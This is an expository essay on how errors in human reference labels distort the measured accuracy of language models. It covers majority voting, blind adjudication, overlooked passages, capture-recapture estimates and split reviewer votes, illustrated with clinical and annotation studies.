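Researchers can attribute labelling errors to a questionable cause. Fang, Nakashima and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, had four annotators label 397 heart-scan reports and used the majority vote to test a fine-tuned Llama model. They examined the three reports with the most apparent model errors and found that many of these were actually errors in the human labels. They suggest ambiguous wording as a possible reason and give the example "the left ventricle is mildly dilated, and has severely decreased function". But that sentence has only one natural reading, in which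 the dilation is mild. An annotator who recorded severe dilation misread it, so "wrong inference" fits better than ambiguous wording.

The voting rule could also have caused some of the faults in the reference. When the four annotators tied on severity, the more severe label became the reference. If that label was wrong, the adjudicators should attribute the error to the tie rule rather than to the two annotators who chose it.

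### Three mismatches that are easy to misjudge

One of the Spanish reports mentioned mild areas of emphysema and a long history of smoking, but did not name chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In five of ten runs, GPT-4 answered that COPD was present. The specialist who set the reference counted an unnamed condition only if the context or medication necessarily implied it, and decided that this report did not meet that standard. The verdict is therefore model fault, although the same answer could have been right under a looser definition. The cause is wrong inference rather than invention, because emphysema and a long history of smoking are evidence of COPD even when the term is absent.

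In the smoking-cessation data from Rahman and colleagues, a participant wrote, "Started my 5th day the struggle is real today". Suppose the reference label is "cravings" and the model answers "smokefree". Both labels describe the message, but the guidelines gave priority to the need that a chatbot should respond to, and a person who has quit but is struggling needs help with cravings. The verdict is therefore "model fault" rather than "not decidable". The cause is differing criteria, because the model's answer fits the facts in the message but does not follow the priority rule.

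In a third example, from psychology, Mistica, Haylock and colleagues (2024), in *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories*, sorted short written memories into five types, including single events and repeated ones. For "swimming with turtles", a human scorer chose a single event and the model a repeated one. The human answer seems more likely because most people rarely swim with turtles, but the person might have lived near a reef and done so often. The three words don't show which is right. Unless the definitions allow adjudicators to go by what is usual, the verdict is "not decidable" and the cause is ambiguous wording.

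### The 120 allergy notes

Suppose the adjudicators can decide all 120 mismatches and find that the model was wrong in 72 and the vote in 48. The vote was then wrong in 40% of the cases counted as model errors. The model's 72 errors make up 7.2% of the 1,000 notes, compared with a measured error rate of 12%. Its true error rate is higher than 7.2% if it shares any mistakes with the vote on the 880 matching notes.

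The adjudicators can be wrong too. If they misjudge 10% of the notes regardless of which side is at fault, the 72 model faults they found imply a real split of 75 model faults and 45 reference faults. On average, they would correctly identify 67.5 of the 75 and wrongly add 4.5 of the 45. If they instead excuse the model for 10% of its faults but never make the opposite mistake, the real split is 80 and 40, because the 72 they found are 90% of the model's faults. A small bias towards one side distorts the split more than the same rate of errors in both directions, so it helps to hide from the adjudicators which answer came from the model.

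### Smoking-cessation messages

Rahman and colleagues carried out a larger review of this kind. Two trained research assistants labelled each message separately and an expert settled their disagreements, so the reference was not a majority vote. A domain expert later reread the messages where a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B disagreed with these labels, without seeing the model's answers.

The model differed from the reference on 15% of the test messages. In these mismatches, the human label alone was wrong 39% of the time, the model alone 55%, and both 6%. This gives the following error rates:

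- model: 15% × (55% + 6%) = 9.2%
- reference: 15% × (39% + 6%) = 6.8%

These figures assume that the expert's verdicts are right and that the model and the reference never gave the same wrong label on the other 85% of messages. Any such errors would raise both error rates by the same amount.

When Rahman and colleagues scored the model against the corrected labels, it differed from them on 9% of messages instead of 15%. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the researchers had first removed most of the "off-topic" messages. On the full test set, with the original labels, the model differed on 35%.

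Many of the human mistakes involved messages with two intents. For example, if a message began with "good morning" and then encouraged somebody, assistants had to label it "support", not "greetings". They had learned such priority rules in training but found them hard to apply. "Differing criteria" describes these mistakes better than "overlooked text", since an assistant could have read every word and still chosen the wrong intent.

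The expert could not see the model's answers but reviewed only messages on which the model had disagreed with the human label. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that correcting only these labels can bias the reference in the model's favour. A second adjudicator would have helped show how many verdicts were close calls.

Rahman and colleagues also reviewed mismatches in the training data, where the human labels look far more accurate than they probably were. They had divided one pool of messages into a training set and an evaluation set, so the share of wrong labels should be similar in both. Yet the expert found wrong labels on 8% of the evaluation messages and only 0.47% of the training messages. The model had probably learned the training labels, including the wrong ones. It differed from only 0.7% of them, so few of them reached the expert. The evaluation set is much better evidence of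 how often the assistants were wrong, although the researchers took the 0.47% as a sign that errors were rare. An evaluator should therefore review mismatches only on items the model did not see in training.

### Why the split varies between studies

The review of autobiographical memories favoured the model more strongly. Mistica and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, on memories that people had scored by hand. They then sampled memories from each of the five types where the model's label differed from the human one. A researcher saw each memory with both labels, without knowing which came from the model, and could choose either or name another type. The researcher chose the model's label for 64% of the 826 memories, the original human label for 31% and a different one for 5%. A second researcher rescored a large subset, and the figures were 66%, 31% and 3%.

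This is good evidence that the human labels contained many mistakes, though it is less precise than the matching percentages suggest. Two people can reach the same totals while disagreeing about many individual memories, and Mistica and colleagues do not report how often the two chose the same label. The researchers also could not answer "not decidable", so they had to count memories like the one about turtles for one side or the other. Finally, the data came from several research groups, which Mistica and colleagues note may have used slightly different scoring manuals, so some apparent human errors may have been correct under the original group's rules.

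A review of newer model output favored the human reviewers instead. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert reread 85 cases in which GPT-5-mini and human reviewers had disagreed about a study's quality. After reading both sides' reasons, the expert agreed with the human rating in 47% of cases, agreed with the model's in 31%, and chose a rating in between in 22%.

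| Study and model | Mismatches reviewed | Only the reference wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistica and colleagues, BERT | 826 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Pietroń and colleagues, GPT-4o | 31 | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | about 860 | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini | 85 | 31% | 47% | 22% |
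| *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Claude 2 | 18 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The split between model faults and reference faults depends on the accuracy of both the model and the reference, and on how the researchers chose the mismatches, so the table doesn't rank the models. BERT is the oldest model in the table and has the highest share of reference faults, probably because it had learned a narrow task well from labels that contained many scattered mistakes. The Claude 2 figures cover only the most extreme disagreements, where a middle rating was always available. An evaluator therefore can't use a figure such as 40% from one project to correct the measured error in another.

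### When adjudicators can see the labels

A review of letters about stroke patients shows that hiding the source does not remove every bias. Cutforth, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Acute stroke CDS*, trained models to find 86 conditions, drugs and other facts that matter in deciding whether to give clot-dissolving treatment. Medical students and clinicians had marked the same kinds of facts by hand.

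A junior doctor saw the human and model annotations for 310 documents together on one screen, without knowing which were which, and marked each annotation as correct or corrected it. The best model, which combined five versions of a medical BERT, had a precision of 94.8%, compared with 94.4% for the human annotators. These figures count an annotation as correct if it has the right label and at least partly overlaps the right passage.

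The human annotators had done much worse in an earlier check against labels that two lead clinicians had agreed on, with a precision of only 79.1%. The two checks used different documents, but Cutforth and colleagues suspect that the junior doctor, who was rating visible annotations rather than making independent decisions, may also have been generous in borderline cases.

If the doctor was equally generous to the model and the people, the comparison is still fair, but both precision figures are too high. The result also covers only precision. In the earlier checks, people found 91% of the relevant facts and the model found 84%, and Cutforth and colleagues consider a missed fact more serious than a false alarm for this treatment.

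The two answers in a yes/no review contradict each other, so an adjudicator can't be generous to both sides. A generous adjudicator will favour the side that said yes, because only a yes comes with a passage that looks like evidence. This may have affected the study of multiple sclerosis notes, in which Hier and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to quote evidence for each symptom it found. They examined its 83 apparent false alarms together with these quotes and judged 45 to be probably valid and missing from the reference. They found no symptoms that the model had clearly invented. The remaining cases included symptoms that the note denied or described as resolved, past symptoms that the model treated as current, and symptoms that it inferred from a drug.

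GPT-5.2 differed from the reference on 105 of the 1,700 answers, or 6.2%. If all 45 probable reference faults are real, 60 mismatches remain, or 3.5%. But the review was not blind, and it left out the 22 symptoms that the model had apparently missed, because the model gave no quotes for them. Some of those could also be reference faults. Hier and colleagues used the review only to describe the errors and left the original scores unchanged, which was the right choice for an unblinded, partial check.

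### When one expert sets the reference and judges the errors

Wals Zurita and colleagues studied causes in unusual detail. They sorted every departure from their reference into nine categories:

- differences in criteria
- misinterpretation of confusing wording
- wrong inference
- ambiguous text
- unjustified errors, such as human distraction or model hallucination
- errors in the reference
- explicit mentions that somebody overlooked
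- conditions that somebody failed to deduce from context or medication
- unrecognised acronyms

The category "errors in the reference" assigns fault without giving a cause, so the categories can't explain why the reference was wrong.

The paper gives exact numbers for only a few of these causes, but it does report how many conditions each side missed or wrongly added:

| | Missed conditions | Of these, kidney disease | False alarms |
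|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 1 | 18 |

The models inferred conditions from medication or context more often than the physicians did. Only one of GPT-4's answers and six of GPT-3.5's were hallucinations. These were mostly about smoking, possibly because the reports used the heading "toxic habits" for both smoking and alcohol. GPT-4 also wrongly reported some conditions when a report gave the condition's name and a colon with nothing after it.

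Kidney disease accounts for nearly half of the gap in recall between GPT-4 and the physicians because the instructions didn't define it. Without this category, the physicians' recall rises from 88.8% to 92.5% and GPT-4's stays at 96.8%.

The way the researchers built their reference may also have favoured GPT-4. The senior specialist who settled the differences between the physicians and GPT-4 saw both answers, and the researchers do not report hiding which was which. The specialist reread all the reports but paid particular attention to these differences. A plausible answer from GPT-4 could therefore have influenced the reference used to score it.

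The same specialist had also checked GPT-4's output during prompt development, and the team revised the prompt until that output was at least as accurate as the specialist's own manual analysis. This gave GPT-4 a chance to match the specialist's view of what counts as, say, kidney disease, while the five physicians received no such guidance. GPT-3.5 may have been at a disadvantage too. If it was right where GPT-4 and the physicians made the same mistake, its answer would count as an error unless the specialist noticed the mistake.

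GPT-4's lead may still be real. It missed far fewer conditions than the physicians, and many of the conditions they missed were explicitly mentioned, so another reader could easily verify them. But the specialist who set the reference also judged the causes of the errors, and found only three mistakes in the reference. Wals Zurita and colleagues see this as evidence that the reference was reliable, but it is weak evidence, because a specialist who applied the same criteria both times would probably repeat any mistake that came from those criteria.

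## Passages that reviewers overlooked

If the majority missed an allergy, adjudicators who reread the 120 mismatches will find it only if the model reported it. Majority voting is also less effective at correcting oversights than most other reviewer mistakes. When a passage is hard to find, the vote can be less reliable than a single reviewer.

### Why omissions differ from other mistakes

Reviewers who overlook text mostly answer no when the correct answer is yes. For example, a reviewer asked whether a patient has a penicillin allergy will miss it if they stop reading before the nurse's entry "rash with penicillin". To wrongly answer yes, they would have to overlook something rarer, such as a later entry that withdraws the allergy.

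Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark the errors in translated news articles and later review their own marks. On the second pass, they deleted only 10% to 11% of their marks but added 30% more for Chinese–English and 41% more for English–German. Some additions may have been wrong, but the revised marks agreed slightly better with those of other translators, which suggests that most of the first-pass mistakes were omissions.

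Reviewers also overlook a larger share of errors in long texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave three radiologists 300 scan reports with 335 known errors, such as "left" for "right" or a conclusion that contradicted the description. The radiologists found and correctly categorised 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors. The figures were 72%, 63% and 52% for X-ray reports, which took them about half a minute each, and 62%, 45% and 35% for the longer MRI reports. Some of the apparent misses may have been errors that a radiologist noticed but put in the wrong category. But the 335 exclude any error that both of the senior radiologists who set the reference overlooked.

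Hier and colleagues, whose reviewers answered 17 questions about each multiple sclerosis note, attribute overlooked passages to the effort of staying vigilant through a whole note. Staying vigilant is harder when the relevant facts are scattered. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model extracted 41 survival events from breast cancer records, while manual reviewers extracted 11. The researchers suggest that the reviewers concentrated on the obvious fields and missed deaths recorded elsewhere, although the totals don't show that all 41 were correct.

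If all three reviewers overlook an allergy recorded in a note, their votes are the same as for a note with no allergy. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 notes record an allergy, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of these but never reports an allergy that isn't there. Each reviewer is then wrong on only 2% of all notes, and any two agree on 97.6%. Yet the majority vote misses about 18 of the 50 allergies, including about three that all three reviewers missed.

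### When voting makes omissions worse

A majority vote of three reviewers records an allergy only if at least two of them find it. If each reviewer independently misses it with probability q, the majority misses it with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, the same formula as for any other majority error.

| Each reviewer misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of five misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
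| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 51% |

When each reviewer has a 40% chance of overlooking a passage, the majority vote is barely better than one reviewer, and adding two more reviewers hardly helps. Above 50%, the vote is worse than one reviewer and gets worse as the group grows, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong.

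Reviewers can find most allergies overall and still miss some kinds more than half the time, and for those kinds a majority vote misses more than a single reviewer does. Suppose three reviewers make errors independently. Half the allergies are in the allergy field, where each reviewer misses 5%, and half are buried in long entries, where each misses 75%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall. The majority vote misses under 1% of the first group but 84% of the second, or 43% overall.

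Such high rates are realistic for some tasks. If the three radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study had missed errors independently, a majority vote would have caught 58% of the errors, compared with 67% for the best radiologist alone. At least one of the three would have caught 91%.

### What missed passages do to a model's score

False allergies in a reference lower a perfect model's measured recall, as an earlier example showed. Missed allergies lower its measured precision instead. Suppose a set of notes contains 20 real mentions of an allergy and the vote misses five of them, but invents none:

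| | Mentions reported | Measured precision | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect model** | 20 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| **Model that misses the same five** | 15 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The reference standard counts the perfect model's five extra finds as false alarms. The second model gets a perfect score because it misses the same passages the reviewers missed. A developer who tried to raise the perfect model's measured precision by making it more cautious could end up with the second model.

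*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify patients who had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the previous year. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, one person read each of 1,067 hospital admission notes, and these readings were the reference. The model answered yes on 86 notes, but only 45 of those answers matched the reference, a precision of 52%.

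When the researchers reread the other 41 notes, they found that the human reviewer had been wrong about 35. The reviewer was also wrong about two of the three notes that the model had apparently missed. If these verdicts are right, and the model and the reviewers were never both wrong about the same note, 81 notes recorded a stay. The reviewers found 46 of these and missed 35 (43%). The model found 80, with a precision of 93%.

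Goodman and colleagues left their published figures unchanged because they had reread only the mismatches. Their reference relied on one reading per note, but a majority vote would probably not have made it much more accurate. If three readers each independently missed 43%, the majority would still miss 40%.

### Factual errors in chatbots' medical answers

Cecil and Freedman studied the passages that reviewers overlooked in a harder task, where they looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases from three chatbots and split them into passages at line breaks. For 140 of the answers, they had instructed the chatbot to insert an error.

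The first-pass reviewers were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. At least two of them read each of 1,741 passages that all its readers agreed contained a factual claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of these passages had an error. They agreed on the other 1,339, of which they labelled only six as having an error.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 judge the passages. The prompt warned it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. For adjudication, they assembled 834 passages:

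- 402 on which first-pass reviewers had disagreed
- 389 that only the model judge had flagged
- 35 where the instructions to the chatbot suggested an inserted error that nobody had found
- 8 that first-pass reviewers had flagged and the judge had not

Each passage went to at least one medical expert, who answered from existing knowledge, and at least one fact-checker, who had passed a recruitment platform's skills test and had to look for a source. The experts found errors in 692 of the 834 and the fact-checkers in 596. Adding these verdicts to the unanimous first-pass labels gave two further references:

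| Reference | Scored against it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | Model judge | 2% | 83% |
| With expert adjudication | Model judge | 90% | 71% |
| With expert adjudication | Individual first-pass reviewers | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checker adjudication | Model judge | 90% | 80% |
| With fact-checker adjudication | Individual first-pass reviewers | 75% | 20% |

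On the first line, the judge looks useless, although it found five of the six agreed errors. Adjudication raised its measured precision to 90%, even though its output did not change. The first reference required unanimity, but a majority vote would also have missed most errors. If three reviewers each independently find 20% of errors, a majority will find only about 10% of them.

Against the expert-adjudicated reference, the medical experts on the first pass had a recall of 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different passages, so this isn't a fair ranking. The medical experts' recall may have been lower because they could rely on memory, while the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer.

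The 90% figures are probably too high, because the judge had helped choose what the adjudicators read. Any error it reported could enter the reference, but errors that both it and the first-pass reviewers missed usually could not. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without adjudicating the new finds. Median precision fell to 81–83%, and median recall to 59–74%. Some of the new apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has adjudicated. Even these runs found far more of the errors than an individual first-pass reviewer did.

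The adjudicators also read the comments of whoever had flagged a passage. Medical experts reported an error in 65% of their judgments before seeing the comments and in another 20% afterwards. The second question told them to assume that the comments were correct, so a persuasive but false comment could have led them to report an error that wasn't there. The extra 20% is weak evidence, but the initial 65% is enough to reject the 2% figure. Even if every passage that the experts did not at first mark as an error was among the 389 that only the judge flagged, roughly a quarter of those 389 would still be real errors.

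Some of the errors that the first-pass reviewers "missed" reflect a difference in instructions rather than oversight. Their guidelines said that they need not verify references, whereas the adjudicating experts' instructions gave a nonexistent publication as an example of a minor error. The adjudicators also agreed poorly with each other. The 81% agreement between medical experts mentioned earlier corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.05, because they nearly always answered "error". Experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of passages. The adjudicated reference is much more complete than the first-pass labels, but many of its labels are uncertain.

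Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on MedExpert, an existing dataset in which reviewers had marked errors in chatbots' answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Among the passages they examined, the judge flagged 65 that had no marked error, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 (78%). One contained a potentially harmful claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis. Other errors were minor or perhaps outside the original task, so the 78% does not measure the dataset's error rate under its own rules.

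### Asking for the passage

An evaluator can require reviewers to quote the passage that supports each yes. If two reviewers answer no and the third quotes "rash with penicillin", someone can check the quotation in seconds instead of letting the majority overrule it. Quoting takes reviewers extra time on each note they answer yes for, and it doesn't help with notes on which everyone answers no.

Software can also attach the passages. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a system that extracts facts from long patient records and links each one to its source, so that clinicians can review and correct the result. Goodman and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo quote the text behind its answers and found every quotation accurate in the 117 notes they checked.

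Someone still has to check extracted facts against the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a table of facts that people had extracted from documents, then asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four unrelated passages. It missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and gave page numbers to support the wrong entries.

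### Counting every find

The evaluator can also mark a note positive if any reviewer reports an allergy. If three reviewers each independently miss 40% of allergies, all three will miss 6.4% of them, while a majority will miss 35%. But one careless reviewer can then cause a note to be wrongly marked positive.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 notes record an allergy and each reviewer misses 40% of them, but now each also wrongly reports one on 2% of the other notes. If all errors are independent, the expected results are:

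| Rule | Allergies missed | Allergies invented |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 18 | 1 |
| Any reviewer's yes counts | 3 | 56 |
| Any reviewer's yes leads to a perfect check | 3 | 0 |

Without a check, more than half of the positive labels would be false, so it is better to treat each find as a candidate and check it. Here that means rereading about 103 notes instead of 1,000.

Skipping the check makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. *Efficient and Accurate Extracting of Unstructured EHRs on Cancer Therapy Responses* had to remove personal details from medical records before labelling them, and it removed every detail found by software or by either of two independent teams. A missed name could identify a patient, which is worse than losing a word or two to an unnecessary deletion.

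Having a second reviewer work from the first one's marks takes less work than two separate readings. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* compared three ways of organising reviewers on pathology reports and found this one the most efficient, with no significant loss of quality. When translators in Riley and colleagues' study revised a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% of them and added 55% to 59% more.

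But people who start from existing marks may trust them too much. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among the real ones, and translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged. An evaluator who shows adjudicators candidate errors can include a few false ones to find out who accepts them too readily.

### Pooling candidates from several models

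Models are a cheap way to find more passages that reviewers may have overlooked. In Goodman and colleagues' study, it cost about $0.03 for a model to read a note and $0.63 to $0.83 for a person. Much of the cost comes from checking the passages found. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical adjudicators $130 an hour and their fact-checkers $30.

Models can mark valid passages that human reviewers miss. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers examined passages that models had marked either as propaganda or as errors in text generated from data. They judged about half of the marks correct, but the correct ones had 24% exact overlap with human marks. Human reviewers also differ from each other. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, and even under a lenient matching rule, the second person's marks covered only 38% of the first's.

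A pool of candidate errors works best if it includes nearly every real error, even if many of the candidates are false. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of models to find errors in translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The panel flagged 97.4% of the errors an author had labelled, and 93.4% of the major ones. It also flagged many acceptable translations, so the paper warns against reading the panel's counts as error rates. These recall figures can't account for errors that both the author and the panel missed.

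The evaluator should use models from different developers, because similar models may overlook the same passages. If the tested models contribute candidates, they should all do so on equal terms. Cecil and Freedman compare their method to the search engine evaluations at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where assessors judge documents that the competing systems have found. A system that arrives later may be at a disadvantage, because its new finds count as false alarms until somebody checks them. Adjudication therefore has to continue as new models appear.

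### Planting known items

An evaluator can estimate how much reviewers miss by adding passages whose answers are already known. Suppose the evaluator inserts 20 allergy entries into notes without one, and reviewers find 13 of them, or 65%, by majority vote. If they also find 26 real allergy entries this way, the estimated total of real entries is 26 / 0.65 = 40, which means they missed an estimated 14.

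This estimate depends on how closely the planted entries resemble real ones. An allergy planted in the first line would make the reviewers look better than they are. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors that conflicted with distant text, for instance by changing a number in a paper's abstract so that it contradicted the results. Its 145 errors tested model reviewers, but the same design would test whether people read to the end.

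Checking the planted items can also change the mix of error types. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into scientific papers and then filtered out unsuitable ones. One filter removed nearly all of GPT-5's errors about implementation, so the remaining set had a different balance of easy and hard types. An allergy planted in a medical note must also fit the rest of the record, and the evaluator has to remove it before anyone uses the data again.

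### Estimating the number missed

Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, needs no planted items. It uses the overlap between two reviewers' finds to estimate how many passages neither of them found. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives a version that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975 for misprints. If two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common:

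estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 allergies and another finds 35, with 28 in common. The second reviewer found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70%. If the second reviewer also found 70% of all the allergies, the total is 35 / 0.7 = 50. Together the reviewers found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47, so they both missed about three.

As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the method requires separate counts of the finds made only by the first inspector, only by the second and by both. An evaluator who keeps only the majority labels loses these counts. The evaluator should also remove false finds before making the estimate. If five of the allergies reported only by the first reviewer were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 50 to 44.

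Chance matters in small samples. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a slightly corrected formula, due to Chapman, to estimate how many of 2,000 betting markets belonged to a particular category:

estimated total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

A keyword search found 49 and a search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. The estimated total was 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. For the allergies, the same method gives 50, with an interval of about 46 to 54. The reviewers have already found 47, so between zero and seven are missing.

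A larger problem is that both formulas assume independent reviewers. Suppose there are really 60 allergies, and ten of them are at the end of medication tables that neither reviewer reads. The reviewers' counts are still 40, 35 and 28, so the estimate is still 50. It implies that the reviewers missed three allergies, when they actually missed 13.

The estimate can also be too low when every allergy has some chance of being found. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of 30 easy allergies and 30% of 30 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 36, and both find 27 of the same ones. The formula gives 48, although there are 60. The overlap consists mostly of easy allergies, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. The estimate is too high if reviewers divide the work, for example by concentrating on different pages, because they then find few of the same allergies.

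Two reviewers' counts can't show which of these situations applies. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers of deaths at work, notes that nobody can test the independence of two sources directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Software engineers use the method to decide whether to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

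With more reviewers, the evaluator can use models that allow for some items being harder to find and some reviewers being more thorough. In a software-testing example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six rounds found 12 different bugs, seven of them only once, and the model predicted 24 in total. An allergy that no reviewer would ever find still doesn't affect the counts, so the evaluator should treat the estimated number of missed passages as a minimum when reviewers are likely to share blind spots.

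## When reviewers read the same text differently

All three reviewers have read the line "Codeine makes her sick" in the note, and they still vote two to one, so more thorough searching won't settle the disagreement. The evaluator needs to know why they differ before deciding what a model should have answered. A better rule removes some of these disagreements, but others remain however carefully people read.

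### Three causes and a test for each

Reviewers disagree about the codeine note because the instructions don't specify whether nausea counts as an allergy. In other cases the note itself is ambiguous, such as one that reads only "Penicillin allergy?" Reviewers can also understand both the rule and the note but judge the case differently. Suppose the rule is to count every probable allergy, and a note describes a child who developed a rash while taking amoxicillin during a viral infection. Viruses can also cause rashes, so two competent doctors could disagree about whether an allergy was probable.

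Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between vagueness and ambiguity in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. A task is vague if its instructions don't show where to draw the line, and ambiguous if they give too little information to identify a single interpretation. In their example, reviewers must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as an insult from the Second World War.

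To test whether reviewers disagreed because a definition was vague, the evaluator can write the missing rule and have them label the disputed notes again without conferring. If adding a sentence that excludes nausea makes the codeine votes unanimous, the vague definition caused the disagreement.

Reviewers can label the same text differently because they define a term differently. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, three master's students extracted facts from 303 articles, with two independent readings of each. An expert settled their disagreements and later rechecked some labels that conflicted with the output of Llama models. The expert corrected 21 of 66 labels on data sharing, 10 of 60 on reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 on pre-registration. The researchers say differing definitions were often to blame. The higher correction rate for data sharing fits this explanation,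 because that question had three possible answers (open, on request or none) and left more room for interpretation than a yes/no question. The expert did not recheck data sharing in the other 237 articles, so some of those labels may still follow the students' earlier understanding of the term.

Reviewers' written reasons help to identify ambiguous wording and can also reveal text that a reviewer overlooked. If reviewers quote the same words but interpret them differently, the wording is probably ambiguous.

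To test whether reviewers hold settled but different views, the evaluator can give them the same notes again some weeks later, mixed with new ones. Reviewers who were guessing or distracted will often change their answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) included such a test in *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. For each dialect (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan), three native speakers labelled the comments. On 96 repeated comments, reviewers gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average, but two reviewers of the same dialect agreed on only about 77% of comments in the whole dataset. Carelessness explains little of this gap, because the reviewers got 98.3% of the clear-cut check items right. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan reviewer labelled 33% of comments sexist and another labelled 55%.

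A reviewer can answer consistently even when the definition is vague. One who has privately decided that nausea counts as an allergy will say yes both times they see the same note. The evaluator should therefore clarify the rule before showing reviewers the same notes again.

Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four reviewers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same reviewers judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing whose answers they were reading, and accepted roughly 90%. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but reviewers were less likely than usual to reject their own earlier answers. The factor of nine is partly circular, because Chew and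 colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves.

They conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable individual interpretations rather than mistakes about a single correct answer. The evidence for this is mixed. The largest source of variation was how readily each person accepted labels in general, which may reflect strictness rather than different readings of the sentences. Differences between items accounted for nearly as much of the variation.

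### What a vote does to a near-even split

Suppose 60% of all qualified reviewers would answer "yes" for a note and 40% would answer "no". A panel of three drawn at random would then have a "no" majority 35% of the time, the same rate at which three reviewers who each err 40% of the time produce a wrong majority. Each time, a model that gives the more common answer, "yes", is marked wrong. The final label doesn't include the vote count, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers disagreed.

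| Qualified reviewers who would say yes | Panel of three returns no | Panel of three is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 73% |
| 80% | 10% | 52% |
| 70% | 22% | 37% |
| 60% | 35% | 28% |

Majority votes become more reliable only slowly as panels grow. When 60% of reviewers would answer yes and 40% no, the majority of an eleven-person panel still answers no 25% of the time. The last column shows that three reviewers will all agree on more than a quarter of these notes by chance, so even a unanimous vote from a small panel can come from a divided population.

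Many evaluators collect only one answer per item, which is worse. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated decisions based on a single rating, and 30% of them differed from the decision the full population of reviewers would have supported.

### Scoring by vote margin

An evaluator who has kept the individual votes can report the measured error separately for unanimous and split items. Suppose the results for 1,000 notes are:

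| | Notes | Mismatches | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanimous** | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| **Split two to one** | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The split notes are a fifth of the set but account for 70 of the 110 mismatches (64%). The overall mismatch rate of 11% is therefore too low for the split notes and too high for the rest.

The split notes may be hard, with right answers that the model often misses, or their labels may be close to arbitrary. Either could explain the 35%. If the reviewer population were divided 60/40 on every split note, a two-to-one vote would favour the less common answer 40% of the time, so a model that always gave the more common answer would have a measured error of 40% on these notes. Another reviewer from the same population would disagree with the majority label on 48% of them. A rate of 35% could therefore come from a very good model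 or a poor one, and the evaluator has to adjudicate some of the 70 mismatches to find out which.

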